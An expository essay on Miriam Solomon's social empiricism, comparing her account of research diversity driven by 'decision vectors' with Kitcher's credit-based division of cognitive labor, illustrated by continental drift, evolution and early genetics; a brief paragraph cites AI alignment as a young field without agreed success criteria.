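# Miriam Solomon's social empiricism: research diversity from biases instead of credit

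## Why a field needs people on several theories, and two explanations of how it gets them

Social empiricism is the philosopher Miriam Solomon's theory of how scientists come to disagree and agree about rival theories, and of when it is good for science that they do. She set it out at length in *Social Empiricism* (MIT Press, 2001). It belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge as something groups produce together. Much of the theory concerns the distribution of research effort, or how a community's people and resources divide among rival theories. Solomon holds that scientists spread out because many different influences, most of them usually called biases, pull them in different directions. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher had explored another explanation, that scientists who want recognition have a reason to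 leave a crowded line of work for an emptier one.

### The problem of distributing effort

Kitcher's paper opens with the chemists of Europe in 1774, almost all of whom favoured the phlogiston theory, on which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Suppose that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist reasoned well from the same evidence, they would all have worked on the phlogiston theory that morning and switched to Lavoisier's once they heard the result. Nobody in charge of chemistry as a whole would want this, because when the evidence is nearly even, the theory slightly behind may well be the true one, and a community with nobody working on it is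 badly placed to find out.

Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from having people on several theories even when everyone could reasonably agree that one of them is inferior. Joseph Priestley probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, but Kitcher thinks this was no bad thing for chemistry.

A second example brings out the arithmetic. A community of chemists wants the structure of an important molecule, and there are two ways to look for it: X-ray crystallography, or guesswork with tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so everyone does crystallography. Kitcher supposes that each method's chance of success rises with the number of people on it and then levels off. In the simpler of the two versions, n people on a method give it a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most the method could ever offer and k measures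 how quickly it responds to extra hands. Assume also that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in all, the community does best to put

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on the better method and the rest on the other, and a split beats unanimity whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

The loss can be large. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 0.5 for crystallography and 0.4 for models, and k = 0.05. If all 100 do crystallography, the chance of finding the structure is just under 50%. If 52 do crystallography and 48 build models, it is about 83%. The second fifty crystallographers together add less than four percentage points, but they would add about 37 if they built models instead.

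The case for spreading out weakens, though, when the workforce is small, when the methods respond slowly to extra people, or when one method is far more promising than the other. Kitcher also considers a version in which a method yields little until it has a critical mass of people. In that version, if the better method could absorb the whole workforce before reaching its ceiling, everyone should work on it. A small field may therefore do well to concentrate on one method. These results are calculated from assumptions, and real scientists do not know their p and k. Kitcher grants this, and takes the numbers to stand in for working scientists' rough sense that a method has too many or too few people on it.

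To accept a theory is to believe it, or at least to judge it the best available, while to pursue it is to do research that applies or extends it. The philosopher Larry Laudan discussed this distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). The community needs its members to pursue different theories, which is possible even if every chemist accepts the favourite. But Kitcher points out that the distinction doesn't remove the difficulty, because a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself seems to have good reason to pursue the theory she accepts. Work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. Working on the less favoured theory begins to look sensible only once she considers what everyone else is doing, and even then something has to make her, rather than a colleague, the one who does it.

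*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) separates the question of which distribution of scientists across theories is best from the question of whether and how a community can reach it. Kitcher's arithmetic bears on the first question. The credit explanation and Solomon's explanation are both attempts to explain how scientists get anywhere near the best distribution when nobody assigns them to theories.

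### Credit, or disagreement

Credit is recognition for a result, together with the jobs, prizes and funding that follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces one influential account of it to David Hull, a philosopher of biology, who argued in 1988 that scientists seek reputation and want colleagues to cite their work as necessary to further progress. Scientists who want this have a reason to avoid crowded approaches. If ninety chemists use crystallography and ten build models, each model-builder can have a better chance of winning credit, even if models are somewhat less likely to succeed. Kitcher shows that under some conditions this incentive is enough to divide a selfish community nearly as well as a wise director would. A chemist can therefore switch to models without thinking they are the more promising method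 for chemistry. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes scientists who respond to grants, prizes and prestige, as well as to what they learn from one another, and who coordinate without any explicit plan.

Solomon starts from the fact that scientists do not all reason alike from the same evidence. They have worked in different places, trained under different people and hold different values, so they disagree about which theory is best. In the 2001 article *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, Solomon uses the term "decision vector" for anything that influences which theory a scientist chooses, whether or not it helps science. Examples are pride, respect for an authority, and the pull of data one collected oneself. Solomon chose "vector" because an influence pushes a decision in some direction, and used it in place of "bias" because "bias" already implies that the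 influence is bad. On this account, scientists who work on a minority theory usually do so because they think it is right.

The dispute over continental drift is the standard example. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved. The match between South America and South Africa supported his proposal, as did fossils from the Southern Hemisphere. But nobody could explain what would move a continent, and the idea of rigid land masses pushing through the ocean floor looked physically impossible. The evidence was inconclusive, but geologists generally took sides, and Solomon finds a pattern in their choices. Supporters of drift tended to have done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere or to be interested in sideways movements of the continents as a cause of mountain-building. Opponents followed a tradition of explaining the earth's features by gradual change,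 and many of them admired Harold Jeffreys, a highly respected British critic of drift with formidable mathematical skill.

Kitcher uses the same dispute and agrees that geology gained from its holdouts, above all Alexander du Toit, who went on developing Wegener's ideas through the 1920s and 1930s. If the physical objections were as strong as they looked, du Toit chose irrationally as an individual, but geology benefited. Kitcher and Solomon both think a divided community can be good, and they partly agree on what causes the division. Kitcher allows that perseverance and personal or national loyalty may sometimes bring a community closer to the best distribution of researchers, and Solomon's list of decision vectors can include ambition. They disagree about how much each cause contributes.

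The pattern among the geologists fits Solomon's account more easily, since they probably didn't spend years doing fieldwork in South Africa to find a theory with few supporters. But credit could also explain the pattern, because a geologist who had collected many southern fossils stood to gain more recognition if continental drift won. The two explanations differ more clearly on how accepting a theory relates to pursuing it. Credit can lead a scientist to work on a theory she does not believe, while on Solomon's account scientists mostly believe the theories they work on.

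### How Solomon's account grew

Solomon came to the subject from natural science and from the philosophy of W. V. Quine, who had urged philosophers to study knowledge using empirical psychology instead of setting rules for it in advance. Her curriculum vitae lists a first-class degree in natural sciences from Cambridge and a 1986 Harvard doctorate on Quine, with Hilary Putnam among her advisers. She taught at the University of Cincinnati and, from 1991, at Temple University in Philadelphia, where she became emeritus professor in 2024. Most of her later work is on medicine and psychiatry.

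Solomon's account began with individual minds. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people often judge by mental shortcuts, such as relying on whatever comes easily to mind or giving extra weight to salient evidence, meaning evidence that is vivid, close or their own. In *Scientific rationality and human reasoning* (1992), Solomon argued that scientists do this too. Her case was the acceptance of plate tectonics, the modern theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates. She held that such shortcuts had played a crucial part in geologists' decisions about it. The paper already judged the shortcuts by their effects on the whole community, so Solomon did not use them to discredit those decisions.

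Two papers of 1994, "Social Empiricism" in the journal *Noûs* and "A More Social Epistemology", developed that standard and gave the position its name. Solomon's 2001 book discusses decision vectors in chapter 4 (from page 51), dissent on pages 65 to 96 and consensus on pages 97 to 116. She treats dissent and consensus as two ends of one scale. By then she was considering pride, ideology and the structure of institutions as well as the mental shortcuts from her 1992 work, and her cases ranged from Darwin's time to cold fusion. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticizes the book's historical side, arguing that Solomon ignores a large body of historical work that had already sought a middle path between realism and social construction.

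In her 2006 article *Norms of Epistemic Diversity*, Solomon turns to the practical question of how much diversity a field needs, and of what kinds. Using recent theories of smell as her main case, she rejects both leaving diversity alone and directing it in detail. She calls diversity "a blunt epistemic tool" and thinks a field can usually diversify adequately in several different ways.

### Bacon's ideal, and what Solomon puts in its place

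Solomon argues throughout against the ideal that good thinking is something an individual does by applying a sound method, without bias or undue deference to anyone. She finds this ideal in Francis Bacon's *New Organon* of 1620, where Bacon told inquirers to free and cleanse the understanding of its "Idols", the prejudices that come from human nature, personal history, language and inherited doctrine. Courses in critical thinking still teach something similar.

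By the time Solomon wrote, historians and sociologists had made it hard to believe that scientists think this way. She describes two reactions. Some writers, among them Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch in *The Golem*, concluded that if unbiased thought is impossible, no one can give useful advice about how scientists should think. Many philosophers retreated to the view that scientists are unbiased enough. Ronald Giere and Kitcher, for example, argued from episodes in geology that the evidence for one side eventually outweighs everyone's biases. Solomon thinks both reactions concede too much to Bacon by assuming that only unbiased thought is worth recommending.

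Solomon argues against that assumption by returning to the problem of distributing effort. When the evidence is inconclusive, clear thinking can establish at most that more than one theory deserves pursuit. It doesn't settle how many people should pursue each one, or who they should be. Kitcher had found the same gap by imagining perfectly rational chemists who all choose the same method. Something other than good reasoning from shared evidence has to divide people among the theories, and in the cases Solomon studies, decision vectors do this.

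Her view of rationality is therefore instrumental, in that a practice is rational if it leads to scientific success. The most important kind is empirical success, meaning a theory's robust results in predicting, explaining or controlling phenomena. She also assesses the rationality of the community rather than of each member. By Bacon's standard, a geologist who overrates her own fossils is simply biased. Solomon would judge the overrating by its effect on geology, and it may have helped to keep drift research going until better evidence arrived in the 1960s. The same habit might do harm in another dispute, if everyone's favourite data happened to support the same theory. Solomon is explicit that biases are not automatically well distributed.

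Solomon says she is not defending sloppy thinking. A more serious worry is that success can only be judged later. In 1930 nobody could have known that the bias of continental drift's supporters would prove useful, so a standard based on results seems to come too late to guide decisions about research. Solomon replies that advice about how to distribute effort is still worth having, even though a community that follows it may fail and one that ignores it may get lucky. That is a fair answer for a mature science, where people on both sides can at least recognise a successful prediction. It is less satisfying for a field that has not agreed on what would count as success.

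AI alignment research is such a field. It aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The field is young enough that several research agendas compete within it, each with its own account of how to make AI systems safe. Some researchers try to read the computations inside a model, some look for ways to supervise work that humans cannot easily check, and others build mathematical theories of how a rational agent would behave. They agree on little about what would count as success, because good behavior in today's tests may not carry over to the more powerful systems that worry them most.

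## How to list and classify the influences on scientists' choices

To judge whether a field has distributed its scientists well among rival theories, we need to know what drew them to the theories they work on. In chapter 4 of *Social Empiricism*, Solomon gives a method for finding this out. An investigator picks one dispute and lists the rival theories, what each has achieved, and everything that led scientists to prefer one theory to another. The investigator then separates the influences that have some connection with a theory's achievements from those that have none.

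### Start with what each theory has achieved

The achievements that matter are empirical successes, which for Solomon include prediction, explanation and control (p. 27). A theory of infection could succeed empirically by predicting where an outbreak will occur, explaining why a past one stopped, or yielding a vaccine.

Solomon ranks these above what she calls theoretical success, which includes simplicity, elegance and breadth of scope. *A Brief Exposition of Miriam Solomon's Social Empiricism* (Roy, 2022) explains why. Empirical success depends on how the world behaves, so scientists cannot make it up, and an inquiry that did not value it would not be science. Theoretical virtues depend more on the inquirers, who can negotiate over them. Solomon thinks these virtues are worth having only when they bring further empirical success, convenience or some moral benefit.

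Solomon excludes only theories with no empirical success (p. 95), so some researchers can still be justified in working on a theory that is well behind its rivals. This is partly because of a position she calls Whig realism, after "Whig history", which reads the past as leading up to the present. Most theories turn out to be false, but Solomon holds that a theory that succeeds empirically usually contains some truth, even if nobody can say what it is until much later. Wegener was right that continents move, though wrong about how. A community that had dropped his theory because of its bad physics would have lost the true part as well.

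The threshold works poorly for new theories because, as Roy points out, scientists learn whether a theory succeeds only by doing research on it. It therefore makes more sense as a test of whether to keep people on a theory that has had a fair trial. In a field where every approach is new, it will not rule out much.

Supporters of rival theories can also disagree about which theory a success counts for. Wegener's supporters counted the matching fossils on the southern continents as a success for drift, but many opponents explained the same fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. An investigator who counts the fossils as a success for drift alone has already taken a side, so it is safer to record both explanations and note what each had to assume.

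### The two classes

On page 56 Solomon defines empirical decision vectors as "causes of preference for theories with empirical success". Non-empirical decision vectors are all other reasons or causes for a choice. The table lists her main examples of both kinds and illustrates how each example might work.

| Influence | Class | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Empirical | A geologist who has handled the southern fossils gives them more weight than colleagues who have only read about them |
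| Availability | Empirical | A chemist judges a theory by whichever experiments come to mind most easily |
| Attachment to one's own data | Empirical | A collector overrates the theory that her own fossils support |
| Preference for novel predictions | Empirical | An astronomer favours the theory that correctly forecast an effect nobody had yet seen |
| Ideology | Non-empirical | A researcher who values the traditional family expects divorce to harm children |
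| Agreement with scripture | Non-empirical | A naturalist rejects evolution because it contradicts Genesis |
| Deference to authority | Non-empirical | A geologist rejects drift because Harold Jeffreys does |
| Peer pressure | Non-empirical | A new lecturer adopts the view that the rest of the department holds |
| Pride | Non-empirical | A chemist will not give up a theory she has defended in public |
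| Competitiveness | Non-empirical | A laboratory backs one theory because a rival laboratory backs the other |
| Conservativeness | Non-empirical | A scientist prefers a theory because it is the established one |
| Radicalism | Non-empirical | A scientist prefers a theory because it overturns the established one |
| Simplicity and elegance | Non-empirical | A physicist prefers the theory with fewer assumptions |

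Solomon estimates that there are between 50 and 100 types of influence. An investigator doesn't need to look for all of them in every dispute, but one who stops at the two or three that people in the field already gossip about could miss others.

The test for the empirical class is easy to pass. Salience passes it (p. 57) because someone who prefers a theory with vivid data is preferring a theory that has some data. The data need not be the best available, and the scientist need not have weighed them fairly against anything else. Solomon says that only empirical decision vectors always help science to some success, but that they do not usually lead to the most success within reach (p. 63). For example, a geologist impressed by her own fossils will end up with a theory that explains some fossils, but she may ignore a rival that explains ten times as many.

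### Two hard cases

Wegener compared the continents to icebergs. Ice floats and can drift because it is lighter than water, and the continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor. The comparison made moving continents easier to imagine, and it began from drifting ice, which Wegener could watch in Greenland. Solomon classes it as non-empirical, although it resembles an appeal to evidence, because the ocean floor does not part in front of a continent as water parts in front of ice. In plate tectonics, the continents ride on moving plates that also include the ocean floor. The many successes of the physics of floating ice were therefore not successes for drift.

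Part of the comparison was sound, though. Continents do stand high because light rock floats on denser rock, and Wegener used this fact to argue that a land bridge made of continental rock could not have sunk to the bottom of the sea. A geologist who favoured drift because of that argument had an empirical reason, but one swayed by the image of a sailing continent did not. The list should therefore record which inference the scientist drew from the iceberg analogy, rather than just the analogy.

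The other case concerns Edward Drinker Cope, an American palaeontologist of the late nineteenth century. Cope accepted evolution but gave natural selection a much smaller part in it than Darwin had. He thought animals' habits and efforts shaped the bodies of their descendants. Cope's fossil horses seemed to support this, and as long as they did, their influence on him was an empirical decision vector, that of salient data. Then palaeontologists found intermediate forms, and the horses stopped counting as a success for Cope's theory. Even if a palaeontologist had gone on being impressed by the same bones for the same reasons, the influence would no longer have been classed as empirical.

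Some influences can therefore be classified only in hindsight, because their class depends on whether the theory really had the success, and scientists sometimes learn this decades after making their choice. This is inconvenient for a historian, but it limits the method more seriously in a live dispute, where some of the entries marked "empirical" today will rest on results that later fail. The best an investigator can do is date each classification, name the success on which it depends, and revisit it when that success comes into doubt.

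### Biases on both sides of the line

The distinction between empirical and non-empirical influences differs from the one between rational and biased influences, though new readers tend to confuse the two. The table lists salience and availability as empirical, even though psychologists treat both as textbook biases. Simplicity, which many scientists and philosophers openly recommend in a theory, is non-empirical.

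Solomon classes an influence as empirical if it connects a scientist's preference with something the theory has got right, whether or not the influence is emotional. She therefore includes attachment to one's own data, even though it is an emotional and rather selfish motive. A mathematician's calm judgment that one theory is more elegant than another counts as non-empirical.

May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, reaches a similar position from psychology. May uses "bias" for any tendency to favour a certain conclusion, so a bias toward the truth is possible, and treats motivated reasoning (reasoning shaped by a person's goals) as neither good nor bad in itself. Even a love of truth can do damage, because someone already convinced that a finding is correct has a motive to manipulate the data until other people believe it too. Solomon makes a similar point about the desire for fame, which drives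 some scientists to higher standards and others to fraud. Listing an influence, or putting it in one class rather than the other, therefore doesn't imply a judgment of the scientist.

### Clough's objection about values

The philosopher Sharyn Clough objects to classifying ideology as a non-empirical influence. She makes the objection in "Solomon's Empirical/Non-Empirical Distinction and the Proper Place of Values in Science", published in a 2008 journal symposium on Solomon's book, and defends the general view behind it in *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values* (Clough 2020). Clough holds that political values are beliefs that people form from experience, some more carefully than others, and that evidence can support or undermine them as it can any other belief. If that is right, a scientist guided by values that are well supported and relevant to the question is responding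 to evidence, and classifying all values as "non-empirical" is a mistake.

Clough's main illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on divorce research. Before the 1990s, as May recounts from the same work, many researchers looked only for harm to the children. It took researchers with feminist values to look for neutral or good effects. One such team, led by Abigail Stewart, found that children were often distressed when they passed from their mother's care to their father's. This appeared to favour giving mothers sole custody, which would have suited the team's politics. But they kept investigating and found that the children mostly dreaded their parents' fights at the handover, not the time with their fathers. Their published conclusion was friendlier to fathers than their politics would have suggested.

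Solomon answered the four symposium papers together in 2008 and returned to the general issue in a 2012 chapter, "The Web of Valief". According to Clough, Solomon questions there whether values are beliefs that anyone can test. Clough replies that Solomon has a particular set of feminist values in mind, and that these are not the kind Anderson was discussing.

The divorce study supports Clough less than it seems to. The team tested a factual claim, that children do better with their mothers alone. The evidence went against this claim, but the team could still care about mothers' interests as much as before. Solomon's definition also concerns whether the preference is connected with an empirical success of the theory, which is a narrower question than whether a belief has evidence behind it. A value could be very well supported without being a success of any theory in the dispute.

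Even so, Clough is right that "ideology" is a poor label for everything that goes under it. A political outlook usually includes factual beliefs, some of which one of the theories will explain or predict. An investigator can deal with most of Clough's objection by splitting the entry. A researcher's expectation that divorce harms children belongs with the empirical influences if it comes from good data she has seen, but not if it comes from a belief that marriage is sacred. For some people, nobody can separate the two, and the investigator should enter a question mark.

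### How to find the influences

Investigators have three main ways of detecting a decision vector, and each has a characteristic weakness.

Historical narrative is the oldest method. A historian reads the papers and letters, finds out where people trained and whom they admired, and works out what influenced them. Solomon's account of the dispute over continental drift relies heavily on such work. The historian can follow one person closely enough to show an influence at work, but depends on what people wrote down, and scientists mostly wrote down reasons. May stresses that people often reach a conclusion first and find the justification afterwards, without noticing. Joseph Priestley's long defence of phlogiston could have come from pride, from conservativeness or from a high opinion of his own experiments. Only the last would be an empirical influence, but his published arguments might have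 read much the same in each case.

Psychology experiments deal with part of this problem, because the experimenter controls what people see and can measure how their judgments shift. Experiments on salience and availability show that both commonly affect judgment, but the investigator still needs historical evidence to show that salience influenced a particular geologist in 1925. Experiments are therefore most useful as a guide to what to look for in the history.

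Statistics can reveal influences that scientists wouldn't admit to or don't know about. The usual method is to compare groups of scientists who differ in the suspected influence and see whether their conclusions also differ. May gives several examples. Industry-funded research commonly produces different results from government-funded research on the same topic. In one comparison of large trials of treatments for heart disease, 57% of those from before 2000 reported that the treatment had an effect. After 2000, when researchers had to register their plans before collecting data, only 8% did. The explanation proposed in that study is that researchers had previously been free to measure many outcomes and report the ones that came out well. Other things about heart research may also have changed around 2000, which is a persistent problem with comparisons of this kind.

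Surveys are cheaper. In one that May cites, over 2,000 psychologists answered anonymously, and 91% admitted to at least one of ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that had not worked. This surprising candour suggests that asking people is worthwhile. But the survey asked what they had done, and people are much less reliable about why they did it.

Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, want a closer analysis than a list provides, one that shows where an influence enters a scientist's reasoning and how it interacts with the evidence and with background assumptions. They also note that some non-empirical influences stay unconscious, which is one reason they doubt that policy makers could ever identify them. Their call for closer analysis is easy to adopt. The list can record whether ideology led someone to ask a new question, as in the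 divorce research, or to discard an unwelcome answer.

### Birth order

Solomon lists birth order as a non-empirical decision vector, relying on a very large statistical study by the historian of science Frank Sulloway. In *Born to Rebel* (1996), Sulloway argued that firstborn children tend to identify with their parents and with authority, while younger siblings grow up more open to unconventional ideas. He gathered data on several thousand scientists who took part in 28 disputes and found that laterborns were more likely to support radical theories, including Darwin's. Solomon wrote an article on the book in 1998. Birth order suits her purposes well because no scientist would offer it as a reason for accepting a theory, and a historian reading letters would probably never think of it.

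Later research has given the claim little support. Jeremy Freese, Brian Powell and Lala Carr Steelman tested it on American adults in *Rebel Without a Cause or Effect* (1999) and did not find that firstborns held more conservative social attitudes. Two much larger studies of personality followed in 2015. Rodica Damian and Brent Roberts used data on about 377,000 American high-school students and found an average correlation between birth order and personality of about 0.02, too small to matter in practice. In *Examining the effects of birth order on personality*, Julia Rohrer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle used national surveys of more than 20,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany. They found no effect on imagination, the part of openness closest to Sulloway's idea, or on four other broad traits, though firstborns rated their own intellect slightly higher.

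None of these studies examined scientists choosing between theories, so they do not strictly repeat Sulloway's work. Scientific controversies might bring out a difference that personality tests miss. But Sulloway argued that birth order affects theory choice by shaping personality. If younger siblings are not generally more open to new ideas, it is hard to see why they would have been so much more open to Darwin's. Birth order therefore does not belong on a list of influences today unless there is new evidence from the field in question.

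Solomon's theory needs many influences on scientists' choices, but birth order doesn't have to be one of them. Still, the failure of the birth-order claim is a reason not to take the other influences on her list on trust. Most of them have never been tested on hundreds of thousands of people, and a pattern found in a few dozen geologists could mislead more easily than Sulloway's data on thousands of people did.

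### What a list can miss

Roy asks how Solomon arrived at her labels and at the figure of 50 to 100, and finds no method behind either. The labels look to him like a rather random selection from the literature on bias. The complaint is fair, because the definition of a decision vector gives an investigator no way to decide whether pride and competitiveness are two influences or one, or whether deference to Jeffreys is separate from deference to mathematics. Two careful people could draw up lists of different lengths for the same dispute. This would do little harm if the list were only used to prompt further inquiry, but it matters a good deal because Solomon counts the entries.

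Two people can partly address Roy's complaint by compiling the list separately, comparing their results, and agreeing on rules for splitting and merging influences before anyone knows which theory the totals will favour.

The philosopher Warren Schmaus raised a different problem in 2005, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). Schmaus thinks that Solomon uses "social" in a very thin sense, to refer to how properties are distributed in a population as an outside observer might record them, and that she leaves out the part social norms play in scientists' thinking. A norm is more than a tendency that many people share, because the members of a group hold one another to it. For example, many geologists in the 1920s thought that nobody should accept continental drift without a mechanism for it. Someone listing individual influences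 might record this as conservativeness in one geologist and peer pressure in another, and miss that it was a single rule which geologists enforced on each other.

Schmaus's point also exposes a gap in the statistical method. Comparing the supporters of two theories reveals only the influences on which they differ. It misses a norm that everyone in the field obeys, even if that norm keeps them all from taking up a third theory. To find such influences, an investigator has to compare the field with a neighbouring one or with itself a generation earlier, or ask newcomers what they found strange about it.

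## How to judge whether effort is well spread

A list of influences explains why scientists took the sides they did, but it doesn't show whether their field gained from the way they divided. For that, Solomon sets three conditions that a good disagreement should meet (*Social Empiricism*, pp. 77, 95 and 117–118):

1. Each of the rival theories has some empirical success.
2. Empirical decision vectors favour the theories in proportion to their empirical successes.
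3. Non-empirical decision vectors favour the theories equally.

The second condition lets a more successful theory attract more support, but only in proportion to its success. Suppose one theory of infection has correctly predicted four outbreaks and its rival has predicted two. Vivid results, familiar results and results that people collected themselves should then draw about twice as much support to the first theory as to the second. The condition fails if one striking photograph persuades the whole field while nobody reads the rival's many dull but accurate measurements.

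Zargar (2024), in *The Implications of Solomon's Social Empiricism about Pseudoscience*, explains why the third condition requires equality. Non-empirical influences are neutral with respect to success, so the overall distribution is fair if each theory has the same number of them. If pride and fashion, for example, draw people equally to two competing theories, any remaining difference in support comes from the theories' results.

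Solomon offers no unit for counting successes, so the second condition is hard to apply exactly. Mendel's ratios could count as one success for genetics, or as one for every plant and animal in which breeders found them. An investigator can use the condition to find a large mismatch between success and support, but can hardly use it to decide whether three influences against two is fairer than four against two.

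### Equal influences and unequal numbers

Solomon warns in a brief aside that an equal distribution of decision vectors is not an equal distribution of labour, so the third condition does not demand equal numbers of researchers on each theory. Some made-up figures show why. Suppose every influence exerts one unit of pull and the pulls add up. Theory A has six empirical influences in its favour and theory B has two, in line with their successes. Each also has four non-empirical influences. The totals are ten and six, so if scientists divide in proportion to the pulls, five in every eight will work on A.

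Theory B would have attracted only two in every eight researchers on its successes alone, but it gets three with the non-empirical influences. Equal non-empirical influences therefore give the weaker theory some protection. That can be useful, since Kitcher's molecule example showed how much a community can gain when some people work on its second-best method.

Solomon counts a decision vector once however many people it affects, because it is a kind of cause, so the number of people on each theory can also differ. One theory may benefit from a large government department's hiring policy and the other from loyalty to a retired professor. Each counts as one influence, though the first may move a thousand people and the second a dozen. A field could in principle meet all three conditions with 95% of its members on one theory. Kitcher's formula gives a number of chemists for each method, but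 Solomon's conditions don't specify how many people should work on each theory. Anyone examining a field should therefore record the people, posts and money on each theory as well as the influences.

### Adding up the influences

To compare the two sides, Solomon needs a way to combine influences as different as religious belief and a vivid set of fossils. She took her approach from social scientists, who regularly explain an outcome by many separate variables. *Multivariate Models of Scientific Change* (Solomon, 1995) offered this approach as an alternative to the unified theories of scientific change that philosophers are tempted to seek.

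The simplest model of this kind is a weighted sum,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

in which each x records whether an influence is present and each w says how strong it is. In a proper linear model, a statistician finds the weights by fitting them to data. Nobody has the data to do this for geologists in 1925. Solomon therefore uses an improper linear model, which ignores differences in strength. An influence counts as +1 if it favours a theory and −1 if it works against it, and the investigator adds up the entries for each theory. Empirical and non-empirical influences get separate totals, because different conditions apply to them.

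The psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that such sums do surprisingly well, though they look too crude to be useful. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), Dawes compared them with the judgment of people who had the same information. For graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings teachers gave the same students later (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). An equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, college grades and the quality of their colleges had a correlation of 0.48. Even a proper model, with weights fitted to some of the students and then tested on others, had a correlation of only 0.38. In another comparison, judges predicted graduate students' grades with a correlation of 0.33, while an equally weighted sum had a correlation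 of 0.60.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. They are swayed by one impressive detail, or weigh the same detail differently from one case to the next. Adding the facts up with fixed weights is at least consistent. Weights fitted to data are best in principle, but with few cases they partly reflect accidents of the sample. A historian of science has very few cases, which is some reason to give every influence the same weight.

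### Genetics from the 1900s to the 1950s

Solomon's example of less well-spread effort is genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure (pp. 81–86). In 1900 botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's finding that pea plants pass on their traits in regular proportions. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan at first doubted that chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus, carried the hereditary factors. But by 1911, after extensive work on fruit flies, he was describing genes as pieces of chromosome arranged in a line. Mendelism, the research programme that grew from this work, became dominant in the United States and Britain.

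Morgan's genetics often predicted offspring very well, and fruit flies made these successes easy to see. Zargar notes that geneticists chose species and traits whose forms were easy to tell apart, and left more complicated inheritance aside. But the best microscope images of the time gave little support to Morgan's idea that genes sit in a neat line, because they showed chromosomes with loops sticking out like the bristles of a brush.

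A more serious difficulty came from embryology. Nearly all of an animal's cells contain the same chromosomes, yet some become nerve and others bone. If the chromosomes control the cell, these differences are hard to explain. Richard Burian and Jane Maienschein have called this Lillie's Paradox, after the embryologist Frank Lillie. Mendelians mostly ignored it. Others took it as a reason to study inheritance through the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) or how the environment regulates the cell. These lines of work, which can be called "non-nuclear inheritance", are the rival that Solomon compares with Mendelism.

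Solomon finds non-empirical influences on both Mendelism and non-nuclear research. American universities and industry gave Mendelism money and posts, and the eugenics movement, which wanted to improve human populations by selective breeding, supported it. The philosopher and historian Evelyn Fox Keller has also documented the ideological appeal of the idea that the nucleus rules the rest of the cell. Non-nuclear research benefited because French and German universities were conservative, with strong traditions in embryology and little room for a new discipline. French biologists also had little hope of outdoing the Americans at Mendelian genetics, but a different approach might get them heard and bring them a success of their own.

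The totals below are approximate and based on Solomon's descriptions. Anyone who reuses the totals should check the sign of each entry against the printed book.

| | Mendelism | Non-nuclear inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical influences | 3 | 2 |
| Non-empirical influences | +4 | +1 |

The empirical totals are largely acceptable, since Mendelism had more empirical success and the empirical influences should have favoured it somewhat. Under the third condition, the totals in the second row should be equal, but Mendelism is three points ahead. Solomon concludes that the influences did spread research over both programmes but favoured Mendelism too heavily.

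The division brought benefits. Boris Ephrussi, who came out of the French non-Mendelian school, did work on the cytoplasm that proved vital for understanding how cells regulate their genes, and so for resolving Lillie's Paradox. But Solomon names three researchers whose results geneticists were slow to take in or never took in. Ruth Sager's work on inheritance through the cytoplasm and Barbara McClintock's on how genes act on one another took many years to gain general acceptance. Tracy Sonneborn found evidence that a cell can pass on features through its existing physical structure, without any difference in DNA, and in Solomon's view geneticists have lost sight of that work altogether. Research that the imbalance kept anyone from starting is harder to trace.

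McClintock's case supports Solomon's verdict less well than Sager's and Sonneborn's do. The genes in McClintock's maize plants were on chromosomes, inside the nucleus, so the slow reception of McClintock's work can't show that geneticists neglected non-nuclear inheritance. It shows at most that they neglected anything that complicated their picture of the gene, and even this is open to dispute. The historian Nathaniel Comfort argued in *The Tangled Field* (2001) that geneticists soon accepted McClintock's discovery that some genetic elements move, and doubted only the theory that these elements control an organism's development.

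### Evolution, continental drift and cancer viruses

Solomon's example of well-spread effort is the dispute over evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 (pp. 68–81). Within a couple of decades most naturalists accepted that species had evolved, but they disagreed about how. Some followed Darwin in treating natural selection as the main cause. Others, like Cope, thought that animals passed on the effects of their own habits, and still others believed that species changed in sudden jumps or in a built-in direction. Each theory explained some facts well. Solomon finds that non-empirical influences favoured several of these theories, and that no theory had an undue share of those influences.

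Solomon also approves of how geologists divided over continental drift between 1920 and 1950 (pp. 86–92), and uses the British geologist Arthur Holmes to show what the division achieved. Holmes had worked in the Southern Hemisphere, and a lecture on mountain-building by the geologist A. J. Bull impressed him. His own research was on radioactivity, which heats the earth's interior, and drift appealed to him partly because it would let some of that heat escape. He proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below carry the continents along, an idea that led toward the theory of seafloor spreading. These influences were not an impartial survey of the evidence, but his *Principles of Physical Geology* (1944), which argued for drift, became the standard textbook in English outside the United States. Many of the young British researchers who later helped create plate tectonics had learned their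 geology from it.

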